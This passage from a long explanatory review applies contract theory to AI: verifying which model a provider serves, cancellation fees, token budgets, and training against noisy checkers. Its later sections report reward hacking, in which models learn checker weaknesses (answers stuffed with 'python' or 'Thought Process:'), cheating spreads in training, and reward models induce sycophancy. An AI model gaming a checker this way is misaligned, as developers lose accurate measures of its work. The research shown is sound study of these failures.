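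| When the customer leaves | Pays 2 per success | Pays 2 for one task or 4 for two, if all succeeded | Pays 4 if at least half the tasks succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one task | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After two tasks | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| At the first success, or after two tasks | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| At the first failure, or after two tasks | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The last column shows the contract based on the running score. Velasevic and colleagues prove that no other contract that works for every exit rule has a smaller maximum payment. For each exit rule, they divide the extra cost of the better model by the largest signal gap that the record can provide. The highest result is the payment. In the example, the most demanding rule is to always stay for two tasks. The extra cost is 2 and the gap is 0.5, so the payment is 4. The number of exit rules grows extremely fast with the length of the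 contract, but a calculation that works backward from the last task finds the most demanding rule without listing them all.

This robustness makes the contract more expensive for a customer that leaves after one task. The customer pays an honest provider 3 on average, compared with 1.5 under either of the other contracts.

False sanctions are a more serious weakness. Suppose a customer with no deadline leaves as soon as the score rises above 1. If the provider always serves Opus, the average score stays at 1, and the failure that pushes the score above 1 can raise it to at most 1.28. The score therefore passes 1 with probability at least 1/1.28, so at least 78% of honest providers would go unpaid. The contract ensures that a provider prefers Opus to Sonnet, but not that the provider makes a profit.

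The customer can protect the provider by refusing payment only when the score exceeds a higher limit. If the limit is 1.2, an honest provider goes unpaid at most 1/1.2, or 83%, of the time under any exit rule. The maximum payment has to rise to compensate. With these two AI models, the limit can't go much higher. The score after one task is at most 1.28, so with a limit of 1.3, a customer who left then would always pay, and the provider would serve Sonnet. A minimum term would help by giving the score time to become more informative. The theoretical model allows for this, because the customer's chances to leave can come once a month instead of after every task.

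In calculations with the leaderboard data, the maximum payment rose relative to what a known end date would require as the longest possible contract grew from 25 to 200 tasks. Velasevic and colleagues also tried a version for customers who don't know the cheap model's success rate. The customer starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets before each task that the provider will fall short of its promised success rate. With the right stake, the winnings exactly equal the running score, and somewhat different stakes require only a slightly larger payment. But the customer still needs both models' costs and success rates to calculate the payment.

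A contract designed to make a provider prefer Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 3.7 also made it prefer Sonnet 4.5 to every other Claude model on the leaderboard. However, a contract that deters the use of one alternative isn't guaranteed to deter the use of others, even those that are both less accurate and more expensive. The success rates come from only 50 tasks, and no actual provider took part. Velasevic and colleagues also assume that customers have enough bargaining power to set the contract's terms, which a small customer may not have.

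### Canceling after the provider has done the work

A customer that cancels a long job halfway may have no results to judge. *Flexibility Versus Security in Agency Contracts with Moral Hazard* (Bozzoli and Pommey, 2026) analyzes this situation for projects in general. One of its examples is Disney, which gave Netflix exclusive streaming rights in 2016 and later decided to withdraw its content and launch its own service. In the paper's model, the agent exerts effort first. The principal then privately learns the value of its best alternative and either lets the project finish or cancels it. If it cancels, nobody sees the outcome, and the agent gets only a cancellation fee agreed in advance.

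If the project goes ahead with probability φ, the bonus for success must be c/(φ(p − q)), because the agent collects it only on projects the principal completes. With p = 0.8, q = 0.5 and c = 3, the bonus is 10 if the principal never cancels and 20 if it cancels half the time.

A larger bonus also makes finishing the project less attractive to the principal. Suppose a project is worth 34 on average before the bonus if the agent works on it, and the principal's alternative is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 40. If the agent is certain the project will go ahead, a bonus of 10 is enough, which costs the principal 8 on average. But the principal will then cancel whenever its alternative is worth more than 26, so the project goes ahead only 65% of the time. To make the agent work despite that risk, the bonus must rise to 15.4, which lowers the chance of completion to 54% and requires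 a still larger bonus. With these numbers, no bonus can make the agent work if the principal is free to cancel.

A cancellation fee stops this process. If the fee is 9.4, the agent's average pay for a finished project, the principal owes the same amount on average whether it finishes or cancels. It then cancels only when the alternative is worth more than 34, which is the efficient choice. But the principal must pay the fee. In this example, it earns less on average with the fee (25.0) than if it gives up the right to cancel (26), although the combined payoff is higher with the fee (31.5 compared with 31).

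Bozzoli and Pommey find that a principal may give up the right to cancel, keep it and pay a fee, or keep it without paying one. The principal gives up the right if motivating hidden effort is expensive and very good alternatives are rare. Otherwise, it offers a fee for less valuable projects, where the agent would have good reason to fear cancellation, and no fee for more valuable ones. As a result, it completes too many of the least valuable projects and cancels too many of the valuable ones.

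Contracts that allow free cancellation always lead to too many cancellations in this model, so Bozzoli and Pommey argue for banning them. A mandatory minimum fee can restore the efficient outcome where principals cancel too often, but it has no effect where they cancel too rarely. The argument assumes that the principal sets the terms and that nobody else can verify its alternative. For an AI provider that has already used the computing power on a long job, the model suggests a cancellation fee close to what the provider would have earned on average by finishing.

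### Choosing a model and a token budget

Even a customer that could verify the model would not know how long the provider let it work. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, study a provider that chooses both the model and the number of tokens, and receives a fixed share of the value of the result. Accuracy rises with the number of tokens x, quickly at first and then more slowly, toward a ceiling M:

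accuracy = M(1 − e^(−kx)),

where k measures how quickly the model approaches its ceiling. The first token adds Mk to accuracy, so if a token costs t, the provider has no reason to start work unless its share is above t/(Mk). As the share rises further, the provider spends more tokens. Many models also use up some tokens before they can give any correct answer. This start-up cost raises the share at which the provider breaks even.

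Sreenivas and Larson fitted this curve to small open models on two sets of test questions. On mathematics problems, the ceiling is 50% for the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 and 82% for the 3-billion-parameter version. They set the larger model's cost per token at four times the smaller one's. By their formulas, the provider breaks even on the small model at a share of about 5% and on the large one at about 15%, but it keeps using the small model until its share reaches 37% because the small model is more profitable until then.

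In the table, one percentage point of accuracy is worth 1 to the customer.

| Provider's share | Model used | Accuracy | Value the customer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | Small | 43% | 37 |
| Just under 37% | Small | 47% | 30 |
| 37% | Large | 70% | 45 |
| 23%, if the customer could dictate the model | Large | 63% | 49 |

The customer does best by offering 37%, just enough to make the provider switch from the small model. An offer slightly below that is worse for the customer than a much lower one, because the customer gives up more of the value and still gets the small model. The customer ends up about 4 points worse off than if it could dictate the model.

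The researchers then let a learning algorithm play the provider without giving it the formulas. It switched models at a share of 41%, against a predicted 37%, and for most other pairs of models the switch also came within 10% to 15% of the prediction. A second algorithm, playing the customer, learned to offer a share close to the best one. Language models playing the provider also chose the larger model more often as the share rose, but they used too few tokens. These results support the formulas more than the particular percentages, because the researchers chose the token costs, usually to make a switch occur.

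In some pairs of models, the provider never switches to the more expensive one. A small DeepSeek model can solve at most 75% of the mathematics problems, compared with 50% for the small Llama, but it uses almost 1,000 tokens before it gets any right. At the cost Sreenivas and Larson assigned to it, it would not be worth using even if the provider kept the whole value. In their analysis, giving the provider a share of the value can lead it to use the more expensive model only if that model is worth its cost.

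### Paying for a second check

All these contracts require someone to judge the results. Sreenivas and Larson show that a fixed cost of checking doesn't change the best share to offer, but a high enough cost makes the contract not worth having. A customer can save money by doing a cheap check first, then a careful one only if the first suggests it is worthwhile. *Clause for Concern*, an early draft on this idea by Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues, gives the example of compiling AI-written code, which is almost free, and then deciding whether to pay a programmer to read it.

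The published version, *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026), applies the idea to question answering. The provider can use one of three older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini or GPT-4o. The customer can check for free whether an answer has at least 250 characters. For $0.30, it can have a person compare the answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo. An answer that wins the comparison is worth $2 to the customer.

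Paying by length alone can't get the provider to use GPT-4o, the most expensive of the three models. Paying for short answers would favor GPT-3.5 Turbo, which writes them most often, and paying for long answers would favor GPT-4o mini. Comparing every answer would work but cost $0.30 per answer. Under the best contract, the customer pays $0.03 for a long answer without any comparison, but has short answers compared and pays $0.47 for those that win. Only 11% of GPT-4o's answers are short, so the comparisons cost about $0.03 per answer on average.

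This contract leaves the customer with $1.00 per answer, 14% more than the best contract that does not adapt to the first check. By the same figures, the provider receives about 5.5 cents on average for an answer that costs it less than half a cent to produce. The size of the customer's gain is uncertain. When Saig and colleagues repeatedly resampled the questions, the adaptive contract was strictly better in about 90% of the samples, by 1.5% to 21%. It was still better when the comparison cost a fifth as much or five times as much.

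They also studied coding, with two initial tests and an optional suite of eight more. If tests are cheap, the customer should run the larger suite only when both initial tests pass. At higher prices, it should run the suite only when both fail, and at still higher prices, not at all. These results assume that the customer wants GPT-5, which solved 65% of the problems. GPT-5 mini solved 60% at about an eighth of the cost. Because test results differ so little between the models and the saving is so large, the customer must offer a very large reward to keep a provider from substituting the cheaper model. Many customers would do better to ask for GPT-5 mini instead.

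The customer could also save money by inspecting at random. If it can commit to a probability of inspection, it can always do a little better by inspecting less often and paying more when an inspection goes well, so there is no best contract, as with Mirrlees's rare penalties. Saig and colleagues rule this out by either requiring that an inspection can only lower the payment, or assuming that the customer can't commit to a probability and inspects at random only if it is indifferent between inspecting and not. In one example, the customer's total cost was 6.6 with a fixed inspection rule, 6.375 with random inspections that could only lower the payment, and 6.315 with random inspections and no commitment.

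## Training AI systems on imperfect outcome signals

An AI provider responds to a contract because it wants the money, but a developer can change a model's behavior through training without offering the model anything. In reinforcement learning, the developer gives the model many problems, marks each answer, and adjusts the model so that answers like the ones that passed become more likely. If a program does the marking, for example by running unit tests or comparing the answer with a key, researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The developer is the principal, the model is the agent, and the marking program is the checker.

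### From a failed answer to a changed model

A language model has no single fixed answer to a problem. It draws each answer at random from a huge set of possible ones, some more probable than others. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, describe one common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem, for example eight.
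2. The checker gives each answer a reward of 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail.
3. The training software subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. The software adjusts the model to make answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative one less probable.

If two answers out of eight pass, each passing answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failing answer has an advantage of about −0.6. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

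Like a sanction, a low reward makes the behavior that led to it less likely, but the model does not have to foresee the low reward, dislike it or reason about it. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses "incentivized" in this limited sense, for behavior that the training signal makes more likely.

The effort condition also changes when the agent is a model in training. Suppose careful reasoning leads to a right answer with probability 0.8 and careless reasoning with probability 0.5. An agent that finds effort burdensome will reason carefully only if the sanction for failing is large enough to outweigh the effort. Computation is no burden to the model, so training favors careful reasoning as long as it passes more often, even if the gap is 0.03 instead of 0.3. Effort counts against the model only if the developer penalizes it, for instance by deducting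 reward for long answers to save computing time. If careful reasoning gains 0.3 in expected reward from passing more often but loses 0.4 in deductions, training will make the model careless.

The size of the sanction hardly matters under this method. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the scale, so a reward of 100 for passing has the same effect as a reward of 1. A developer with a noisy checker therefore has to improve the checker or train for longer, whereas a principal with a noisy signal can threaten a larger loss.

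### Random mistakes by the checker

If a checker makes random mistakes, the average reward for a right answer is the probability that a right answer passes, and the average reward for a wrong answer is the probability that a wrong one passes. The gap between them is

J = true-pass rate − false-pass rate,

the same factor by which faulty tests shrink the signal gap. A perfect checker has a J of 1, and a checker that ignores the answer has a J of 0. If wrong answers pass more often than right ones, J is negative.

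Rad and colleagues derive how the share of wrong answers, w, changes during training:

dw/dt = −η · (J/σ) · w²(1 − w)².

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. One factor of w(1 − w) arises because training compares right answers with wrong ones, so it needs both. The other arises because the same adjustment to the model changes a probability less when it is already close to 0 or 1. Everything else in the formula is positive, so the sign of J determines whether the model gets better or worse. Rad and colleagues estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of training steps needed, but predict that any positive J eventually leads to the same accuracy.

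They tested this on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, using about 10,000 Python problems and a checker whose verdicts they flipped at random. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of a separate set of problems on its first attempt.

| Right answers that fail | Wrong answers that pass | J | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 10% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
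| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

Learning changed direction where the formula predicts. The noisy runs all stopped after 1,410 steps, so the experiment could not show whether they would have caught up.

The checkers in the two rows with a J of 0.3 make different errors. One passes 70% of wrong answers, so if one answer in eight is right, about five of every six answers it passes are wrong. The other fails 70% of right answers, so it passes very few, but all of those are right. The second checker is better for training, although the first kind was better for sanctions because false alarms hurt agents that had worked. In training, the developer doesn't have to compensate the model when the checker fails a right answer.

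Noise can also lower the final accuracy. Many developers add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, and training then settles where the reward and the penalty balance, at an accuracy that depends on J. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an experiment by El Mansouri and colleagues with such a penalty and a fixed amount of training. Random errors reduced accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending strongly on the model, although part of the loss may be due to an unusual training setup.

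Other models have learned despite a lot of noise. In work by Lv and colleagues that the survey covers, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test even though the researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions. It reached 75.9% without noise. But Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size, collapsed when they reversed the rewards on 30%, although that much noise should only have slowed its learning.

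How the errors cluster also matters. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs and sometimes reversed the verdicts on a whole group of answers, which reverses every advantage in the group. If this happens with probability e, the average advantage is (1 − e) − e = 1 − 2e times its normal size, so at 30% noise the model still gets 40% of the signal. Without noise, the model scored 0.89, roughly the share of tests its programs passed. The score stayed within about one percentage point of that at up to 20% noise and within about two at 30%, but fell substantially at 40% noise and above. The test set had only 90 problems, so the true losses could be several points larger.

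Reversing single answers lowered the best score more than reversing whole groups together. At 10% noise, the best scores were 0.86 and 0.89 respectively, though this comparison rests on a few runs. Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. The best score was 0.87 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.70 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, compared with 0.90 with the real tests.

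A developer that knows a checker's error rates can correct for them. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, adjust the training signal using separate rates for false passes and false fails. One version needs only the false-fail rate, which the developer can estimate by sending some rejected answers to a second checker. According to Gupta and Joshi, this raised accuracy from 20.4% to 31.2% when the checker wrongly rejected certain formats, but by only 1.2 to 2.8 points with a real checker.

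### Mistakes that a model can learn to trigger

The results so far mostly concern random errors. Real checkers tend to repeat the same mistakes, and a model can learn what triggers them. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, introduced such errors into a checker for sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Their smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, was right about 21% of the time before training.

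| Mistake planted in the checker | Right answers after training |
|---|---|
| None | 85.6% |
| Fails half of the right answers at random | 84.1% |
| Passes half of the wrong answers at random | 82.2% |
| Fails right answers in one common format | 85.2% |
| Passes wrong answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% |
| Passes any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| Passes any answer containing "python" | 0.6% |

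At the start of training, the word "python" is rare, so the checker makes few mistakes and J is close to 1. An answer with the word always passes, while an ordinary answer passes about one time in five, so training makes the word more common and the checker's error rate rises. Random errors can't grow like this because nothing the model does makes them more frequent.

The trigger word "certainly" did less harm than "python" because the model still did the sum properly after writing it. Once nearly every answer passed, there were no failures to learn from, and progress stopped. With "python", the model wrote something that looked like a program and invented its output, so training rewarded a habit that replaced the arithmetic. Egashira and colleagues tried dozens of three-word phrases as triggers and found the same pattern. Common phrases that usually accompanied wrong answers led to collapse,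 while phrases that accompanied right ones led to a plateau.

The checker's initial error rate is therefore a poor guide to how well the trained models will do. When the checker passed near misses on both sides of the true value, the range it accepted was wider but centered on the right answer. When it passed them on only one side, it made fewer mistakes at first, but the trained models did worse.

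Systematic false fails are less dangerous, since a model can learn to avoid them. When the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen switched to Chinese and kept learning. The other model, OLMo3-7B, got past the language detector by inserting repetitive English words. Random false fails sometimes did harm, though. Randomly failing half of OLMo's correct answers lowered its final accuracy from 93.5% to 80.0%.

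Egashira and colleagues also used a perfect checker occasionally, much as a principal might audit some jobs. Using it every tenth step prevented most of the harm from errors that cause a plateau, but preventing a collapse required using it every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the rewarded phrase and learned to give right answers alongside it.

Planted words are artificial, but some language models used as judges have similar weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that was susceptible to phrases that typically begin a solution. After training against it, 94% of the model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers. On one set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model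 rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Those rates imply a J of about 0.9 for the rules and 0.5 for the language model, before any model has learned to exploit their weaknesses.

Ordinary weak tests may do less damage. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) measured false passes from unit tests that already had gaps. The share of false passes did not grow during training, which is what the theory predicts for a checker with a positive J. But nearly half of the reward for these false passes went to programs with real bugs, and this reward was concentrated in particular tasks, which the average did not show.

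A wrong answer key causes a different kind of systematic error, because the model can't trigger it at will. Zhu and Kang replaced correct reference answers with a model's own wrong answers. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Correcting for the error rate did not help, even with the true rates, and only rechecking the answers did.

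### Qualities that the checker leaves out

A checker with no errors may still measure only part of what the developer wants. Holmström and Paul Milgrom analyzed this problem in 1991 for people who divide their effort among several tasks. If the employer rewards the tasks it can measure, workers shift effort to them from tasks that are hard to measure. For example, a programmer who earns a bonus for code that passes tests spends less time making the code readable.

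Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the argument to AI systems. The agent has a fixed amount of effort to divide among several qualities, each with diminishing returns, and the principal gives quality i a weight of wᵢ. The evaluation covers only some qualities and gives those a weight of rᵢ. A parameter λ, between 0 and 1, describes how far the evaluation drives the agent's behavior, as opposed to the principal's real goals. The agent then behaves as if the weights were

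λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for a measured quality, and (1 − λ)wᵢ for an unmeasured one.

Dividing each by wᵢ gives what Wang and Huang call the distortion index. The index is lowest, at 1 − λ, for the unmeasured qualities, so the agent puts less effort into them than the principal would choose. If the agent put more than that into one of them, it would have to exceed the principal's choice for every other quality as well, which is impossible because total effort is fixed.

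Suppose there are two qualities, both with a true weight of 1, and each equals the square root of the effort spent on it. With 10 units of effort, the principal wants 5 on each. If the evaluation covers only the first quality, with a weight of 1, and λ is 0.5, the agent spends 8 on the first and 2 on the second, and the principal's total value falls by 5%. If λ is 0.8, the agent spends 9.6 and 0.4, and the loss is 17%.

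The same index can exceed 1 for measured qualities. If human raters struggle to tell a pleasing mistake from an uncomfortable truth, a reward model (a program trained to predict their ratings) overweights pleasing the user. The index then predicts sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. It also predicts padded answers if raters score longer answers higher.

A developer can often calculate how strongly a reward model responds to each quality, which is rarely possible with a human boss, but still has to estimate what users value. All unmeasured qualities have the same index, so the developer cannot use it to tell which of them will suffer most. The calculation also leaves out any quality that nobody thought to list.

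The distortion that Wang and Huang present as inevitable is a departure from an ideal division of effort. Training on an incomplete measure can fall short of that ideal and still improve every quality compared with no training. Their model fixes total effort, so it leaves out the original moral hazard problem of getting the agent to work at all.

They argue that the problem grows when agents use tools, because each pair of tools can fail in its own way. If each tool and each pair must be checked, 10 tools create 55 qualities to check and 100 tools create 5,050. A developer that adds two checks per tool would cover 36% of the qualities with 10 tools and 4% with 100. These percentages assume that each quality needs a separate check. A test of the finished job can catch faults in many combinations at once, though it will not show which combination failed.

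### An auditor that also responds to rewards

Developers can also train a second model to inspect the first one's work. Agarwal and colleagues analyze this as a game between a solver and an auditor. The solver gains g from giving a persuasive but wrong answer. If an audit exposes the answer, the solver's reward is B less than for a good answer. The auditor gains R for catching a bad answer, loses k for each audit, and loses a further f if the answer is good.

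Let m be the probability of an audit. A bad answer brings the solver g and costs it mB on average, so it is indifferent between good and bad answers when

m = g/B.

Let a be the probability of a good answer. An audit earns the auditor (1 − a)R − af − k on average, and it is indifferent between auditing and not auditing when

a = (R − k)/(R + f).

Each player's rate depends only on the other player's rewards. The penalty B appears in the audit rate but not in the rate of good answers. With g = 3, k = 1 and f = 2, the equilibrium is as follows.

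| Penalty for the solver (B) | Reward for a catch (R) | Audit rate | Good answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 30% | 75% |
| 20 | 10 | 15% | 75% |
| 10 | 20 | 30% | 86% |

Doubling the penalty halves the amount of auditing but doesn't change how often the solver gives good answers. If more than 75% of answers were good, audits would catch too few bad ones to be worthwhile. The auditor would stop, and the solver would go back to giving bad answers. Raising the auditor's reward for catching bad answers does help, because it keeps auditing worthwhile when bad answers are rarer. *Penalty has no impact on crime*, a 1990 paper by the political scientist George Tsebelis that Agarwal and colleagues cite, makes the same argument about crime.

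The result depends on the auditor being free to stop auditing. A principal that committed to auditing 30% of answers and then doubled the penalty would deter bad answers completely. Agarwal and colleagues propose a partial commitment, in which a judge reviews every answer the auditor flags and a random share of the rest. If the judge condemns 90% of bad answers and 20% of good ones, and the penalty is 20, random review has to cover at least 3/(20 × 0.7), or about 21%, of answers to deter the solver even if the auditor never flags anything.

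Models in training may not settle at these equilibrium rates. When auditing becomes rare, the solver gives more bad answers, which makes auditing worthwhile again, and this cycle may keep repeating. Agarwal and colleagues therefore let a controller change the rewards during training. It chooses among eight sets of rewards and favors those that have recently given the best results on held-out problems, where an undetected wrong answer counts as the worst outcome.

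In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, the solver and the auditor both start as Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. The solver either writes a Python program or declines to answer, and the auditor either writes one test meant to expose a bug or declines. A "hallucination" here is a wrong program that the solver submits. The table gives hallucinations as a share of all tasks, including those the solver declined.

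| Training | Problems like those in training | LiveCodeBench (programming contests) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 85.3% |
| Solver alone | 62.2% | – |
| Both models, fixed rewards of 0 or 1 | 60.8% | 84.0% |
| Both models, fixed rewards with penalties | 59.8% | – |
| Both models, adaptive rewards | 28.6% | 56.8% |

The reductions are 52% against the best baseline on the first set of problems and 32% against fixed rewards of 0 or 1 on the second. Much of the gain came from declining to answer. On LiveCodeBench, the adaptive solver solved fewer problems overall than the one with fixed rewards of 0 or 1, but a larger share of its answers were correct. It mostly declined problems it would have failed. When the researchers forced it to attempt them, it failed 86% in the first set and 99% in the second.

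The fixed penalties failed in the way the theory describes. As right answers became more common, the auditor almost stopped auditing. A little over halfway through training, it flagged nothing 99.7% of the time. The solver received 0.1 for an undetected wrong program, the same as for declining to answer, so a guess could only help it.

The other baselines gave the solver no reason to decline either, because a wrong program and no program both received zero reward. This makes them weak tests of whether changing the rewards is better than choosing good fixed ones. Rewarding a solver trained alone with 0.1 for declining did not solve the problem, because it then declined 97.5% of the time. A solver trained alone with a penalty for every wrong answer would have been a more informative comparison. Each method also had only one training run. The main runs did not vary the penalty by itself, so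 the prediction that a larger penalty reduces auditing is untested here.

### How well a trained model fits the theory

Wang and Huang argue that a model can be treated as an optimizer because it only has to behave as if it were one. Much of the evidence is consistent with this view. Models moved toward whatever passed more often, found ways to avoid unfair failures and, in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, stopped auditing when it was no longer worthwhile.

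Economic theory fits training less well when the model never tries the rewarded behavior. In the theory, an agent who knows about a large enough reward can choose an action it has never taken. Egashira and colleagues also trained a version of Qwen that never happened to write "python" during training, so the loophole that guaranteed a pass for using the word had no effect on it. Similarly, in Rad and colleagues' formula, a share of wrong answers that starts at 100% stays there because there is no right answer to reinforce.

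Training examples that contain cheating can introduce the behavior to a model that lacks it. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers first trained six models on a set of solutions, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the models, both Qwen, began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, while the rest, including Llama-3.1-8B, cheated little or not at all. All six had the same incentive to cheat, so a model's existing tendencies matter as well as what the checker rewards.

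Random rewards have no signal gap and should not improve a model, but they raised one Qwen model's score on a mathematics test by 21 points, compared with 29 points for correct rewards. Llama models gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the reason. The training software may amplify habits that already served the model well, or the model may have seen the test questions before. Either way, a higher score after training does not prove that the checker's verdicts caused the improvement.

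The comparison also fails because mistakes harm different parties. A worker who suffers a false sanction loses income and may leave, so an employer has to offer enough to keep people despite its errors. A model in training can't leave, so the developer doesn't have to offer it anything to stay. The developer bears the harm from false failures instead, because they waste computing time and reduce accuracy. When the checker is a program, the developer also has no trouble committing to sanctions, because it loses nothing by giving a reward of zero and has no reason to relent.

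## Restricting and rewarding AI agents in use

A released model's weights usually stay fixed while people use it. If a firm cuts an AI agent's computing budget after a failed job, the cut does not change the model the way a low reward in training does. On the next job, the agent has no information about the cut unless the firm includes a record of it in the text the model reads. A threat can therefore affect a fixed model's behavior only through that text, and the effect depends on how earlier training shaped the model's response to it.

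*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) sets three conditions for a genuine incentive. The principal must be able to set it, and the agent must be able to observe it before acting. The incentive must depend on verified results, because an agent rewarded on the basis of its own report can simply report success. The incentive must also change what the agent can do or what it receives, so a computing budget that the agent cannot use does not count. Promising a bonus in a prompt does not meet these conditions, although it may still change what the model writes.

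### Points assigned in a prompt

Malenfant tested whether models follow payoffs that a prompt assigns to them. Two agents each have a case with several possible actions, one of which is secretly unsafe. An agent can spend its turn on its own work and earn a private reward, or it can give up reward to find out which of the other agent's actions is unsafe and then post a warning.

To isolate the incentive, Malenfant replaced the other agent with a script. The team always succeeded if the model helped and always failed if it did its own work. Helping cost the model k points, plus the 0.35 points it would have earned from its own work. In return, it received a share α of the team's reward of 1 point. A model that maximizes its own points should help if

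α ≥ 0.35 + k.

In the effort condition without noise, the signal gap is 1, the effort cost is 0.35 + k, and a model that does not help loses its share, α. If k is 0.10, for example, the model should switch to helping once its share reaches 45%. Helping was always worthwhile for the team as a whole, since it gained 1 point and cost at most 0.75.

Each model made 3,015 decisions across 67 combinations of cost and share. The table shows how often it helped.

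| Model | All cases where helping paid less | Helping paid 0.05 less | Helping paid the same | Helping paid 0.05 more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 69% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 0% | 3% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46% | 15% | 100% | 100% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 70% | 67% | 79% | 99% |
| Fable 5 | 98% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.6 Sol switched at a share that differed from the prediction by 0.013 on average. The average difference was 0.024 for Nemotron-3 Ultra and 0.030 for Claude Opus 4.8. Muse Spark and Fable helped more than half the time in every combination, so they had no switching point to compare with the prediction.

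The small error for Opus is somewhat misleading because it covers only choices near the predicted switch. Opus helped in 15% of cases when the payoff for helping was 0.05 lower, but in 46% of all cases when that payoff was lower, so it helped more often when the difference was larger. Fable helped in 97.9% of the cases where its assigned payoff was higher for doing its own work.

Mistakes in arithmetic don't explain these choices, because every model was right at least 99.7% of the time when Malenfant asked separately which choice paid more. In its explanations, Fable typically acknowledged that its own work paid slightly more, but gave priority to keeping the other agent from an unsafe choice. Such explanations are not always reliable, but these fit what Fable did.

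Fable was much less helpful in the full game, where a second model replaced the script. It sought the information in 56% of cases when doing so was free, 6% when it cost 0.15 and 0% when it cost 0.40. One possible reason is that help always worked in the scripted version, but in the full game it worked only if the other agent also did its part.

Larger groups reduced effort in some models too. As the group grew from two agents to ten, the share of Opus agents that paid for information fell from 90% to 15%. For Sol it fell only from 100% to 96%. Even so, all ten Sol agents chose correctly in just 69% of games, about the rate expected if each agent were independently right 96% of the time.

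The experiment shows that some models can follow a stated payoff very precisely, but not that they would work harder to keep their computing budget. The points had no use outside the prompt, which made the private payoff the model's objective, so Sol may have been following instructions. A firm whose model follows instructions that well could tell it to check its work. The scripted test also had no noise, so it provides little evidence about how models respond when careful work may still fail.

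### Rewriting the instructions after bad results

A firm can also respond to failures by changing the agent's instructions. Malenfant used a program that lets a model review its past attempts and scores, then proposes new instructions and keeps those that score better. With Muse Spark, the team success rate rose from 22% to 100%, but the share of agents that paid for information fell from 51% to almost zero.

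The new instructions relied on a pattern in the games. The action with the highest visible value was always the unsafe one, so agents could avoid it without checking. Success with the new instructions fell to 12.5% when Malenfant removed the pattern and to zero when it was reversed. With its original instructions, Muse Spark succeeded in 89% and 100% of these games, respectively.

A principal that saw only the team's results would have concluded that the new instructions had solved the problem. Malenfant's remedy is to score instructions on sets of games that look identical but have different hidden facts, so no single guess can be right in all of them. Instructions chosen this way led Muse Spark and Opus to keep checking both when the pattern held and when it didn't.

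### Threats, tips and extra resources

Su compared incentive wording with real resources in 240 runs, using 60 office tasks such as scheduling meetings and answering questions about documents. Half of the runs used a prompt with a competitive message that "your bonus and continued employment depend on demonstrating success", and the rest used neutral wording.

Su also varied the resources. The basic version used a small model with 1,200 thinking tokens and one attempt. The better version sent the more valuable tasks to a larger model with 3,000 tokens, checked every answer, and allowed a second attempt after a failure.

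| Share of tasks solved | Neutral wording | Bonus and job threat |
|---|---|---|
| Basic resources | 90% | 87% |
| Extra resources | 100% | 100% |

The wording had no detectable effect (p = 0.62). But the small model already solved nearly every task except the 15 scheduling tasks, so it had little room to improve. The experiment is better evidence against a large effect of threats than against a modest one.

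In *Prompting Science Report 3*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) offered to tip models or threatened them before difficult test questions. The offers and threats generally had no significant effect on overall accuracy, though they changed the results on individual questions. A model can't verify such a promise or threat, and if it starts each conversation afresh, it can't learn from experience whether anyone carries it out.

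With the extra resources, success on the scheduling tasks under neutral wording rose from 60% (9 of 15 tasks) to 100%. The average cost per task was 4.8 times as high, assuming that the larger model costs four times as much per token. Su calculates that, at that cost, reaching perfect success raises the value per unit of cost only if the basic version succeeds less than 21% of the time.

This is evidence about ability, because Su provided the resources before the work began and no model stood to lose them by failing. A larger model with more time and a second attempt will do better whether or not it responds to incentives. Taking those resources away after a failure would make the next job go worse, but that doesn't mean the threat of losing them improved the previous one.

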